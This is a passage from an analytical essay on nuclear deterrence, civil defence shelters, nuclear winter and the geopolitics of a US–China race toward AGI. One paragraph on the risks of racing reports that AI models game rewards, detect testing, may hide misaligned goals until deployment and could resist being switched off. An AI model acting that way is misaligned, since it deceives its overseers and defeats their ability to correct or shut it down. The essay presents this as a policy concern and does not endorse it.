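Fallout can kill people much farther away. An explosion near the ground pulls up thousands of tons of soil and debris, which mix with radioactive material and come down over the next few hours, often tens of kilometres downwind. If the fireball stays clear of the ground, there is little local fallout, but blast and heat cover a larger area. An attack on missile silos would probably use explosions at or near the ground, while an attack on cities might well use explosions in the air. A fallout shelter could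 therefore help a farmer downwind of a silo field more than it would help an office worker in a city centre.

Fire is the hardest of these dangers to plan for, because it can drive people out of a shelter when the fallout is at its worst. FEMA advises leaving a burning building even in a dangerously radioactive area, since the fire will kill sooner.

### The protection factor

A shelter's protection factor is the radiation dose outside divided by the dose inside. FEMA considers a factor of 10 or more adequate. The middles of large concrete buildings and most basements reach it, but cars and wooden houses without basements do not.

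Suppose fallout has settled by one hour after the explosion and is then delivering 10 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation) an hour. This is about 100 times the level at which FEMA draws the edge of its "dangerous radiation zone", so this would be one of the worst places to be. The dose rate falls roughly as time to the power −1.2, so after t hours it is 10 × t^(−1.2) gray an hour, which is about 1 at hour 7 and 0.1 at hour 48. The total dose from hour 1 to hour 48 is 50 × (1 − 48^(−0.2)), or about 27 gray. The last column shows what FEMA expects to happen to people who receive such doses without treatment.

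| Protection factor | Dose by hour 48 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (outdoors) | 27 gray | Death within 2 to 5 days |
| 2 (poor shelter) | 13.5 gray | Death within 5 to 12 days |
| 10 (adequate shelter) | 2.7 gray | Moderate illness, probable survival |
| 40 (good shelter) | 0.7 gray | Slight fall in blood cell counts, almost certain survival |

Most of the danger comes early, since someone who stayed outdoors for 48 hours would receive 87 percent of the dose in the first 24. Two hours in the open starting at hour 3 would add nearly 4 gray, a dose that kills about half of the people who receive it. The same two hours starting at hour 48 would add only 0.2 gray. That is why FEMA wants people to stay inside for at least 12 to 24 hours before evacuating.

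But in this example, someone who left the shelter at hour 48 and lived outdoors in the same place for the next 12 days would receive another 7.4 gray. That would probably be fatal, even though the body tolerates a slow dose better than a sudden one. People in the worst areas would have to move somewhere less contaminated after the first days or stay inside for weeks.

### Which countries have shelters

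A 1963 law put Switzerland well ahead of its neighbours in nuclear shelters, according to the Bangkok Post's *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network*. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population* describes a standard design with a reinforced concrete shell, blast doors, filtered air and an emergency exit. Most shelters are in the basements of homes, but some are much larger. NPR's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers* (2026) describes one in Lucerne, designed in the 1970s for 20,000 people, then a third of the city's population.

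Finland counted its shelters after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Protothema's *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023), 91 percent could withstand a conventional attack and 83 percent had equipment for gas or nuclear emergencies. The shelters must be ready within 72 hours, according to *Preparedness in their blood* by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. The Swedish figures below come from *Good to know about civil defence shelters* by MCF, Sweden's civil defence agency.

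| | Provision | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | About 370,000 shelters, in principle with places for everyone | Owners have five days to get them ready |
| Finland | 50,500 shelters with 4.8 million places, for 5.5 million people | Up to 72 hours to get ready |
| Sweden | About 64,000 shelters with seven million places | No food supplied; a stay of at least three days |
| United States | Ordinary basements and large buildings | No national network of stocked public shelters |
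| Russia | Soviet-era shelters and deep metro stations | No reliable public count of usable places |
| China | Air-defence basements and tunnels in cities | No reliable public count of usable places |

The countries with the best-documented shelters are therefore not the ones competing to lead in AI. The United States once took sheltering more seriously. *Shelter Assistance* (1976), a federal guide, describes a nationally funded survey that looked for fallout protection in existing buildings. FEMA now tells local planners to do something similar where homes lack basements. In 2024, a Russian state research institute announced a mobile shelter that could hold 54 people for 48 hours, but this does not amount to a shelter programme for a country of over 140 million. Chinese law requires many new city buildings to include basements for air defence, but these may lack blast doors and filters.

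Even a rich country can have almost no shelter space. Poland's two legally compliant shelters have room for 28,287 people, or 0.08 percent of the population, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland builds emergency shelters for 28,000* (2026).

Building shelters on the Swiss scale would be expensive but possible for a great power. Swiss homebuilders who don't provide a shelter pay 1,400 francs per place instead. At that price, places for 340 million Americans would cost roughly $540 billion, between the Pentagon's and the Congressional Budget Office's estimates for Golden Dome. Construction would also take many years, and other countries could see it happening.

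Shelters also take time to prepare. According to FEMA, a missile attack might give officials only 15 to 30 minutes to issue a warning, so the Swiss and Finnish schedules for preparing shelters rely on a crisis building up first. People could still run down to an unprepared basement and get most of the protection from fallout, but it might be full of bicycles and have no toilets. Swiss shelters can technically house people for weeks, but current plans are for stays of a few hours to a few days at a time, and the government recommends storing a week's food.

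### Hunger, and the dispute over soot

A week's food would not be enough if the war damaged harvests around the world. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Scientists named this effect "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could wipe out humanity, cites the best-known recent estimate, by Xia and colleagues in 2022. They fed several amounts of soot into climate, crop and fishery models, then worked out how many people each country could feed. These are three of their scenarios:

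| War | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, crop production falls by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. The last column assumes that all international trade in food stops and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. If the world instead shared its food equally, wasted none and gave people all the feed grain, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

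The 150-million-tonne scenario now looks extreme. It requires 4,400 warheads to hit urban targets, but the United States and Russia together have about 3,600 on missiles or at bomber bases, so they would have to bring others out of storage. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) uses 2,000 warheads in its largest scenario, and the committee considers it more likely that a country would use about half its arsenal than all of it. A smaller war could still be a global disaster, as in Xia and colleagues' second scenario, which involves only 500 warheads.

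The main scientific dispute is over how much soot would rise high enough. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team led by Jon Reisner of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a bomb over part of Atlanta and found that most of the smoke stayed low. Critics object that the area included a country club and had little to burn. Reisner's team assumed dry air and 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimetre over the whole area, while experience from the Second World War suggests that firestorms need more than about 4 grams.

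Redfern and colleagues ran their own fire simulations and found that humidity had the largest effect on how high smoke rose. Humid air carried it higher, while strong winds kept it lower. This suggests that the dry Atlanta simulation understated the danger. But Redfern's team simulated burning logging debris, not a city, and their model did not account for rain washing out the smoke. One of them, Owen Toon, also co-wrote the famine estimates. Neither this study nor the Atlanta simulation has shown what would happen in a modern city fire. FEMA thinks firestorms are unlikely in American cities because of how they are built, though it adds that nobody understands such fires well.

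The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not settle the dispute. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people and economies would respond. It recommended that research teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare results. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal affects their judgement. His suspicion is a reason to check the laboratories' work independently, but it is not evidence about how high the smoke would rise.

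Famine could also follow without any cooling if a country lost its refineries and fertiliser plants. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez et al., 2025) covers the loss of electricity and industry as well as the loss of sunlight, because modern farms depend on all three.

### Do shelters weaken deterrence?

President Kennedy urged Americans to prepare fallout shelters during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and people argued about the idea for the rest of the Cold War. Critics said that mass shelters could weaken deterrence by making nuclear war seem survivable. A government that expected to lose fewer citizens might take more risks, and its rival might think it was preparing to strike first. Defenders replied that shelters only save lives. They argued that war might come by accident, and that no sane leader would start one just because shelters had reduced the expected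 deaths among their citizens from 60 million to 30 million.

Who is right depends on how many warheads would arrive. Suppose a ruthless government would accept losing up to a million of its own people, and each arriving warhead would kill 500,000 without shelters and 250,000 with them. Shelters then raise the number of warheads the government would tolerate from two to four. If it expects 50 to arrive, there is practically no chance that four or fewer will, so shelters should not affect its decision. The superpowers were in roughly this position in the later Cold War, so the defenders had the better argument then.

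Now suppose the government believes that AI has improved its first strike and missile defences so much that only three warheads would arrive on average. If each arrives independently of the others, the chance of a tolerable outcome is 42 percent without shelters and 82 percent with them. The critics have the better argument, because shelters matter most to an attacker that can already destroy or intercept most of the enemy's warheads.

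The rival could cancel this advantage fairly easily. If it built enough weapons to raise the average from three to six, the chance of a tolerable outcome would fall to 29 percent, lower than before anyone built a shelter. It could also wait two weeks before firing the missiles on a submarine that survived the first strike. By then, people with three days' supplies would have had to come out.

An attacker would also struggle to use its shelters without revealing its plans. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, but moving millions of people underground the day before would warn the target. If the government instead ordered people to shelter as it launched, many would have to use whatever building was nearest.

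In 1978 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders and at least 10 to 20 percent of people in cities, but it did not believe that this would embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. This historical evidence supports the defenders of shelters, but only in the case where their argument was already strong, because Soviet leaders faced thousands of American warheads rather than three.

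Nuclear winter could deter an attacker even if shelters and interceptors worked perfectly. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that the smoke from a successful first strike could ruin the country that launched it, an idea Ross calls "self-assured destruction". *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) makes the same argument but acknowledges that the amount and height of the smoke are very uncertain. That uncertainty could weaken the deterrent, because a government determined to attack could probably find a scientist who expected the smoke to stay low. The amount of smoke would also depend on the targets. China's silo fields are in deserts, where there is little to burn, so a strike confined to them might produce little soot. A strike that also hit ports, air bases and command centres would burn parts of many cities, and so would any retaliation.

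Shelters in countries without nuclear weapons, such as Finland and Switzerland, raise none of these problems because those countries cannot launch a nuclear first strike. Fallout planning in the United States or China is also fairly harmless, because sheltering in existing basements would save many lives in a small or accidental war but would do little to protect an attacker whose cities were bombed in return. A rush to build blast shelters alongside a missile shield and better submarine tracking would be more alarming.

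### Bunkers for leaders

Governments have spent more per head on protecting themselves. The United States has a command bunker inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and another at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania, and for three decades it kept a secret shelter for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex on roughly 1,500 acres about 30 km southwest of Beijing. Satellite images showed deep excavations, and American officials believed the complex would include hardened bunkers to protect leaders in a war, including a nuclear one.

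Leadership bunkers weaken deterrence by making war less dangerous for the few people who decide whether to start one. They also strengthen it by making it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing those people first, which matters particularly for China because its nuclear command is so centralised. The second effect is probably larger, because a leader who emerged after a month would still have lost the capital, most of the government and perhaps their own relatives, and a leader who expects to survive the first minutes has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Satellite images cannot show which effect the builders intended.

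### Refuges and stored food

Some researchers have proposed refuges that would keep a small population alive through a catastrophe so that humanity could recover. A refuge would be easy to feed. A minimal diet of about 1,900 calories a day takes roughly 200 kg of grain a year, so 2,000 tonnes could feed 1,000 people for ten years. At the same ration, feeding 340 million Americans for five years would take about 340 million tonnes, nearly a full American maize harvest. A government could build such a reserve over a decade or two, but I know of no great power that has announced a plan to do so.

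At around $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $85 billion before storage, which is less than half the Pentagon's estimate for Golden Dome.

Some places might serve as refuges without any construction. In Xia and colleagues' models, Australia and New Zealand stay much better fed than most countries, although both might receive large numbers of refugees. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself in a nuclear winter if all its trade stopped, including trade with Australia. New Zealanders would still have to manage without imported fuel and machinery.

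This weakens the case for building refuges against nuclear war in particular. *Extinction of the human species* considers it unlikely that such a war would kill everyone directly, so some people in the southern hemisphere would probably survive even without refuges. Refuges might add more protection against a severe pandemic, which could reach New Zealand too. They offer little to a government considering a first strike, because a thousand survivors could not run a great power.

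## Who gains: the record of nuclear superiority and the likely returns to an AI lead

No great power is likely to gain from a nuclear war, so a lead in weapons or AI has to benefit the leader without one. The best evidence on whether a lead does so comes from nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country that had them for four years, and it had far more than any other country for about two decades after that. Political scientists have counted how often such advantages got states what they wanted.

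### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear stockpile was tiny at first. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a historical study, puts it at 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The Air Force could not have used them quickly. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and the bombers had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the crews together could prepare two a day, so 50 bombs would have taken almost a month. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target, and about half of the 303 bombing runs missed by more than 3 km.

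The Soviet Union had the stronger army in Europe. American planners thought it could overrun the continent in about six months, and some estimated two months.

The monopoly probably made Stalin more cautious. He asked for an occupation zone in Japan, and when President Truman refused, the Soviet military forbade its ships and planes to go near the island of Hokkaido. Soviet troops overstayed a deadline to leave Iran in 1946 but were gone by May. The Soviet government also dropped its demand for control of the Turkish Straits. But Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe throughout the monopoly, and in June 1948 he cut off the land routes to West Berlin. He did not wait until he had his own bomb, but he applied pressure in one isolated place, made few preparations for a wider war, and accepted defeat once Western aircraft were supplying the city.

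This evidence is weaker than it looks. Soviet leaders privately feared an American nuclear strike if war came, but there is little direct evidence that they considered this risk when deciding what to do about Berlin. The Soviet Union had just lost about 27 million people, so its leaders had other reasons to avoid a war. American accounts are also not always reliable. Truman later suggested that his threat to drop the bomb had driven Soviet troops out of Iran, but *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017) points out that he never made such a threat.

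### Do states with more warheads get their way?

Two studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* seemed to give opposite answers. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) looked at 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. He counted a state as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent, and as the winner if it achieved its goals. He took outcomes mainly from the long-established International Crisis Behavior dataset. Superior states won more often. His explanation fits Fearon's auction of risk, because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one, even if its opponent could certainly retaliate.

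Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied 210 "compellent" threats made between 1918 and 2001, rather than crises. In each, one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. A threat succeeded if the target complied before the challenger had to use force. According to Perkovich, their later book found that nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons. States with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded only 16 percent of the time. In a separate sample of 348 territorial disputes, nuclear-armed states won concessions 35 percent of the time and other states 36 percent.

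It is safer to conclude from the lower success rate that nuclear weapons gave no visible advantage in making demands than that they are a handicap. Nuclear-armed states had only ten successes, which at a 20 percent success rate implies about 50 threats. With numbers that small, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Three of the ten successes also came from the same event, in which the United States, Britain and France each told Serbian forces to pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo.

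Each side then attacked the other's data. Sechser and Fuhrmann, in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II* (2013), noted that the superior side won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises by the dataset's own coding, and compared this to flipping a coin. That comparison is unfair because a coin toss always has a winner, and some of the crises did not. Their stronger objection was that many of the victories were successes of deterrence. Kroenig counted the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 as an American win, but the United States was trying to prevent an attack on Taiwan, not to make China give anything up.

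Kroenig (2013) objected that almost nothing in the threat data predicts success, including the balance of conventional forces and the stakes. In some of the models, the weaker side is even more likely to succeed, which he took as a sign that the data were flawed. These results may instead reflect what states choose to demand. If a strong state demands a province, a weak one demands the return of a fishing boat, and each succeeds 30 percent of the time, their success rates are equal even though strength has helped the strong state gain more.

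The two findings can both be true. Kroenig measured whether states achieved their goals against nuclear-armed opponents, including the goal of keeping what they already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann measured whether states could make others give something up, and many of the targets had no nuclear weapons.

### What counts as superiority

Both results also depend on how one measures nuclear strength, as Logan (2022) found in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* when he repeated both studies with new data. He objects that governments look at much more than warhead totals and often misjudge their rivals' forces. In his version of Kroenig's analysis, superiority was not a significant factor in who won, according to *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*.

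Whether nuclear superiority helps also depends on the size of the gap. In *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), Abby Fanlo and a co-author tested every possible cut-off for superiority. Superior states win more often if one extra warhead is enough to count, but the advantage disappears if the larger arsenal must be at least twice the size of the smaller. When the ratio was 18 to 1 or more, the weaker side deterred its opponent 82 percent of the time, and at 50 to 1 the stronger side always failed. The United States now has about six usable warheads for each Chinese one, a ratio at which superiority already seems to bring no advantage.

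That analysis does not show that a country does better with fewer weapons. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, the research article behind it, argues that a vastly weaker state usually gives in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. The crises that occur are therefore mostly ones in which the weaker side cannot back down. A large arsenal could be winning many concessions that never enter the data, so the Carnegie Endowment's warning that an American build-up could backfire goes further than its statistics support.

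Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) that this selection problem undermines both camps. When two states enter a crisis knowing each other's arsenals, each has already decided that the dispute is worth the risk, so comparing the arsenals won't predict who backs down. Nuclear strength should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise. Japan, for example, went to war in 1941 without knowing that the United States would have an atomic bomb by 1945. Their draft *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024) puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent.

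In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) rely on documents instead of statistics. They re-examine four crises that advocates of superiority often cite, including the Cuban missile crisis, and conclude that leaders found superiority irrelevant at best. They complain that advocates leave out concessions by the stronger side. In 1962 the Soviet arsenal was about an eighth the size of the American one, yet Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. This is good evidence that Kennedy didn't feel able to dictate terms. It is less useful for judging whether Khrushchev felt weaker, which Kroenig's theory depends on.

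Taken together, the studies give little support to the idea that having more warheads lets a state coerce another nuclear power. An advantage in conventional forces might occasionally make coercion possible. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can sometimes coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening a limited conventional victory, but it would have to win without provoking a nuclear response, and such opportunities should be rare.

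### North Korea

North Korea probably has 50 to 60 warheads, so the United States has more than 60 times as many. That puts the two countries in the group where the stronger side always failed, though few crises have involved a gap this large. The United States has demanded for three decades that North Korea give up its nuclear programme, and has backed the demand with sanctions, military exercises and occasional threats.

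Nuclear weapons are only part of the explanation. In 1968, 38 years before its first nuclear test, North Korea captured an American spy ship, the USS *Pueblo*, and the United States failed to get it back by threats. North Korea held the crew for 11 months until an American general signed an apology, and it still has the ship. Even against a country without nuclear weapons, a war to recover the *Pueblo* would have harmed the United States far more than losing the ship did, and North Korea's leaders knew it.

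North Korea's small arsenal has helped it refuse other countries' demands, but its own nuclear threats have had little success. In 2013 Kim Jong Un threatened a pre-emptive nuclear attack unless the United Nations lifted its sanctions and the United States and South Korea cut back their military exercises. Sechser and Fuhrmann count this threat as a failure of nuclear coercion.

North Korea's refusal to disarm has also helped keep it poor and isolated, while South Korea has become rich under American protection. The United States is much better off than North Korea by almost any measure, but it cannot make North Korea do what it wants. Similarly, a country that led the world in AI could have most of the wealth and influence but no way to force a nuclear-armed rival to disarm.

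### Five ways AGI could change a country's power

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, consider what would happen if the United States or China built AGI. They expect it to affect the balance of power in five ways:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more control over the information that people around the world see
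- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, meaning that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended or stop obeying people
- political effects that follow from all of this

CNAS sees limits to each of these and doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant. A state would have to put AGI to work on tasks that matter, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives, which may sometimes be impossible. Similarly, in 1948 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons but not enough crews, aircraft or targeting information to use them well.

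Growth is the most promising of the five for the country that leads. If AGI raised American growth from 2 to 6 percent a year, the economy would be about 47 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. A rival could prevent this with nuclear weapons only if it was willing to start a war over it. The main limits are physical, since new designs still have to be tested, procured and produced.

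The leader would find it harder to extend its influence over information to a rival. China already blocks many foreign websites and could block foreign AI too. The leader would probably gain more influence in countries without an AI industry. CNAS wants the United States to offer those countries AI systems compatible with democracy, without unnecessarily constraining their choices.

New military capabilities would bring the largest gains if they could defeat a nuclear deterrent, but doing so looks difficult against a country that sees the threat coming and adapts. Better drones or logistics could still decide a conventional war and might discourage a rival from starting one.

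The last two could easily leave the leader weaker. The country with the most advanced AI would probably experience its failures first. If AI put millions of people out of work, the leader might face unrest before it saw much of the growth. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society.

### How large the American lead is, and how quickly rivals catch up

After 1945, American planners wanted to know how long they would have the bomb to themselves. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that decisions about diplomacy and demobilisation depended on the answer. The monopoly lasted four years, while the American lead in AI is about seven months by the estimate Pimpale uses.

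The value of a seven-month lead depends on the speed of progress. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a country seven months behind would be behind by almost six years of progress at today's pace. The leader would have a serious advantage in a conventional war, but it might not be enough against a nuclear deterrent, because the leader would also need time to build whatever its AI had designed.

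The United States has a clearer lead in computing power. In a 2025 dataset from the research group Epoch AI, it had about three quarters of AI supercomputer capacity and China about 15 percent, although the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's machines. With five times the computing power, American companies could run five times as many copies of an equally good model. This could matter more than having a slightly better model, particularly if AI does much of the work in research and the armed forces.

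A lead in AI models is hard to keep because others can learn from the leader, buy its products or steal from it. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar abilities about four months later.

Stealing a model could be faster still. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit in about four and a half hours. Rendall and colleagues cite researchers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Spies also sped up the Soviet bomb, but Stalin's engineers still had to produce the plutonium, whereas a thief with a stolen model would need only enough chips to run it. CNAS suggests that the United States prepare to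 steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops it first, so its researchers apparently don't think such a lead would be secure for either country.

Companies also give models away. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have published their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Open weights reduce what the leader gains from keeping its own model secret, and they give poorer countries access to AI they could not have trained themselves. They also help a company that is slightly behind win users from the leader. China could therefore gain influence abroad even while the United States has the best model.

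A secret lead would be different. By Downes and Glaser's reasoning, a rival that doesn't know about a new capability cannot take it into account before entering a dispute, so revealing it might change the outcome. But the leader would have to prove the capability was real, which would give the rival a reason to develop countermeasures or, at worst, to attack.

### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries have usually gained more from spreading important technologies through their economies than from inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in several branches of science and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States became the largest industrial power. Ding attributes this to how widely American firms adopted machine tools and to the many engineers the country trained to use them. If AI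 follows the same pattern, how many hospitals and factories use it well will matter more than who builds AGI first.

Ding describes the competition as a sprint to build advanced AI followed by a marathon to adopt it. Brian Jackson, a RAND researcher, builds on this in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) and adds the harm from accidents. Like his colleagues, he counts five races: developing AGI, adopting AI in the economy, using it in the armed forces, dominating the global market, and avoiding a competition to cut corners on safety. He expects accidents to be routine, because companies are adding unpredictable AI agents to systems already too complicated for anyone to foresee every failure. He cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing agents.

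A country that starts later could therefore come out ahead. If the leader gains 10 units a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents, its net gain is 6. A follower that starts seven months later but loses only 2 to accidents has a net gain of 8 a year, and its total overtakes the leader's 28 months after the leader started. But if the head start let the leader gain 15 a year, its net gain would be 11 and the follower would never catch up. Whether Ding and Jackson are right about AGI depends on whether an early lead keeps growing. The record of past technologies supports their view, but none of those technologies could do research on improving itself.

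The US and Chinese governments may have different goals for AI. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. If so, the United States could reach AGI first and still fall behind China in AI over the longer term.

### The three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues think the United States would be unwise to race for AGI, because it could lose the race, start a war or lose control of AI.

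A country that is ahead can easily overlook the risk of losing. At most one country can win, and if the United States races, China may compete harder. The United States might then have less time to make its AI safe and no better chance of finishing first.

Besides the fear of a shift in power, Rendall and colleagues describe two other ways competition could make war more likely. It could push governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, which might appeal most to a state that was falling behind and doubted its leaders would have time to respond. It could also raise the risk of a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

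The third risk, which has no close parallel in past arms races, is that an AI could behave well until it is deployed and then pursue a different goal. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Rendall and colleagues point out that current models knowingly break rules to earn rewards and can often tell when someone is testing them. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more. A superintelligence of this kind could harm everyone, including the winner of the race, without hating anyone, and it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

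A rough calculation shows how this affects the case for racing. As in the earlier race game, coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If neither country races, each has an even chance of coming first, and there is a 5 percent chance that everyone loses control. If one country races alone, its chance of coming first rises to 70 percent, but the chance of losing control rises to 15 percent. Racing is worthwhile only if the harm to that country from losing control would be less than 7.6, which is below the 10 it would gain by coming first.

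The decision is closer if the rival is racing anyway. Holding back might then leave the country with a 30 percent chance of coming first and the same 15 percent chance of losing control, while racing would bring its chance of coming first back to 50 percent but raise the chance of losing control to 20 percent. Racing is then worthwhile unless the harm from losing control would be greater than about 21. People who think losing control could mean human extinction would still hold back, but a government that expected something like a very bad industrial accident would race.

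Rendall and colleagues therefore rely heavily on their judgement that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. CNAS's account of Chinese policy supports that judgement, though it describes a messy and changing approach. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race that China has not fully joined.

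### Who would gain or lose

The table combines the size of the AI lead with what happens to deterrence. Deterrence can fail in two ways. The rival might conclude that its weapons no longer protect it and give in, or a nuclear war might break out. The table has no row for a short lead that makes the rival give in, because the rival could expect to catch up within months. The entries are judgements and all assume that people keep control of AI.

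| | Leader | Rival | Leader's allies | Neutral states | AI companies | Ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead of months, deterrence holds** | Gains some wealth and influence | Also gains from AI, with slightly less influence | Gain access to good AI | Gain, and can choose between suppliers | Gain, but competitors soon copy them | Most gain from cheaper services; some lose jobs |
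| **Lead of years, deterrence holds** | Gains great wealth and conventional strength | Loses influence but stays independent | Gain, but depend more on the leader | Gain technology but lose bargaining power | Leader's companies gain most, if the state leaves them alone | Depends on who receives the profits |
| **Lead of years, rival gives in** | Gains the most power | Loses its independence | Safe from the rival, but not from the leader | Have no one else to turn to | Leader's companies gain; the rival's lose | Avoid a war, but have little protection if the leader abuses its power |
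| **Lead of months, nuclear war** | Loses many cities | Loses many cities | Some are attacked | Lose trade and perhaps much of their food | Lose data centres, staff and customers | Tens of millions or more die |
| **Lead of years, nuclear war** | Might lose few cities, or dozens if its plan fails | Probably destroyed as a great power | Rival may attack them if it cannot reach the leader | Lose trade and perhaps food | Survivors depend on the leader's government | Millions could die, mostly in the rival's country |

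The leader does very well in the second row without defeating anyone's deterrent. Trying to move from there to the third row is worthwhile only if the risk of war is very small. For example, if the second row is worth 10 to the leader, the third 15 and a nuclear war −200, the chance of war must be below about 2.3 percent. A government that already expects to grow rich from AI has little to gain from threatening its rival's survival, and it has more to lose from a nuclear war than anyone else.

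## Scenarios and exercises with human players

Analysts study how a war might begin by writing scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how events might unfold, and by running exercises, also called war games or tabletop games. In an exercise, people play the roles of governments or companies and choose what to do as a crisis develops.

### Four ways a war could start

Most published accounts of a war between the United States and China over AI follow one of four paths. In each, the step in bold is the one least likely to follow from the step before it.

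| Path | Steps |
|---|---|
| **Taiwan** | 1. Chip controls or an American lead in AI worsen China's prospects. 2. **China's leaders decide that this is reason enough to blockade or invade Taiwan.** 3. The United States intervenes. 4. Each side attacks the other's ships and bases. |
| **Attack on data centres** | 1. One country nears an AI that its rival thinks would be decisive. 2. The rival finds out in time. 3. It concludes that hacking won't be enough. 4. **It fires missiles at data centres in a nuclear power's homeland.** 5. The victim hits back at military targets. |
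| **Sabotage that escalates** | 1. One country hacks the other's AI project. 2. The damage is discovered, or spreads to something like a power grid. 3. The victim decides who did it. 4. **It answers with physical force.** 5. The exchange continues. |
| **Fear of a disarming strike** | 1. A crisis begins over something unrelated to AI. 2. One side comes to believe that AI has exposed its nuclear forces. 3. It disperses them and raises their alert level. 4. The other side thinks it is preparing to attack. 5. **One of them strikes first.** |

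Each path ends in a war between two countries. Whether it grows into a world war depends largely on where it starts and whose territory is hit.

### How much of the world's chip supply is in Taiwan

Taiwan matters to AI because of one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design. The usual figure for the island's share of advanced chip production, about 90 percent, comes from an estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group that Taiwan had 92 percent of the capacity for the most advanced chips in 2019. The two organisations later estimated 69 percent for 2022 and projected 47 percent for 2032 as new factories opened elsewhere.

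Taiwan probably still makes well over half of the world's advanced chips, and a larger share of the ones that American AI companies need. TSMC makes nearly all of the AI processors designed by Nvidia, the leading supplier. It now produces some in Arizona, but it introduces its newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan, and most of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory also happens there.

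### Do the factories protect Taiwan or endanger it?

Some people in Taiwan call its chip industry a "silicon shield". An invasion would probably stop production, and China's own electronics industry relies on Taiwanese chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, and that in the first year China would lose about 17 percent of its output and the United States about 7 percent.

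China could not expect to capture Taiwan's chip factories in working order, because they need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories if China invaded. That threat would deter China only if chips were an important part of what it wanted or feared losing.

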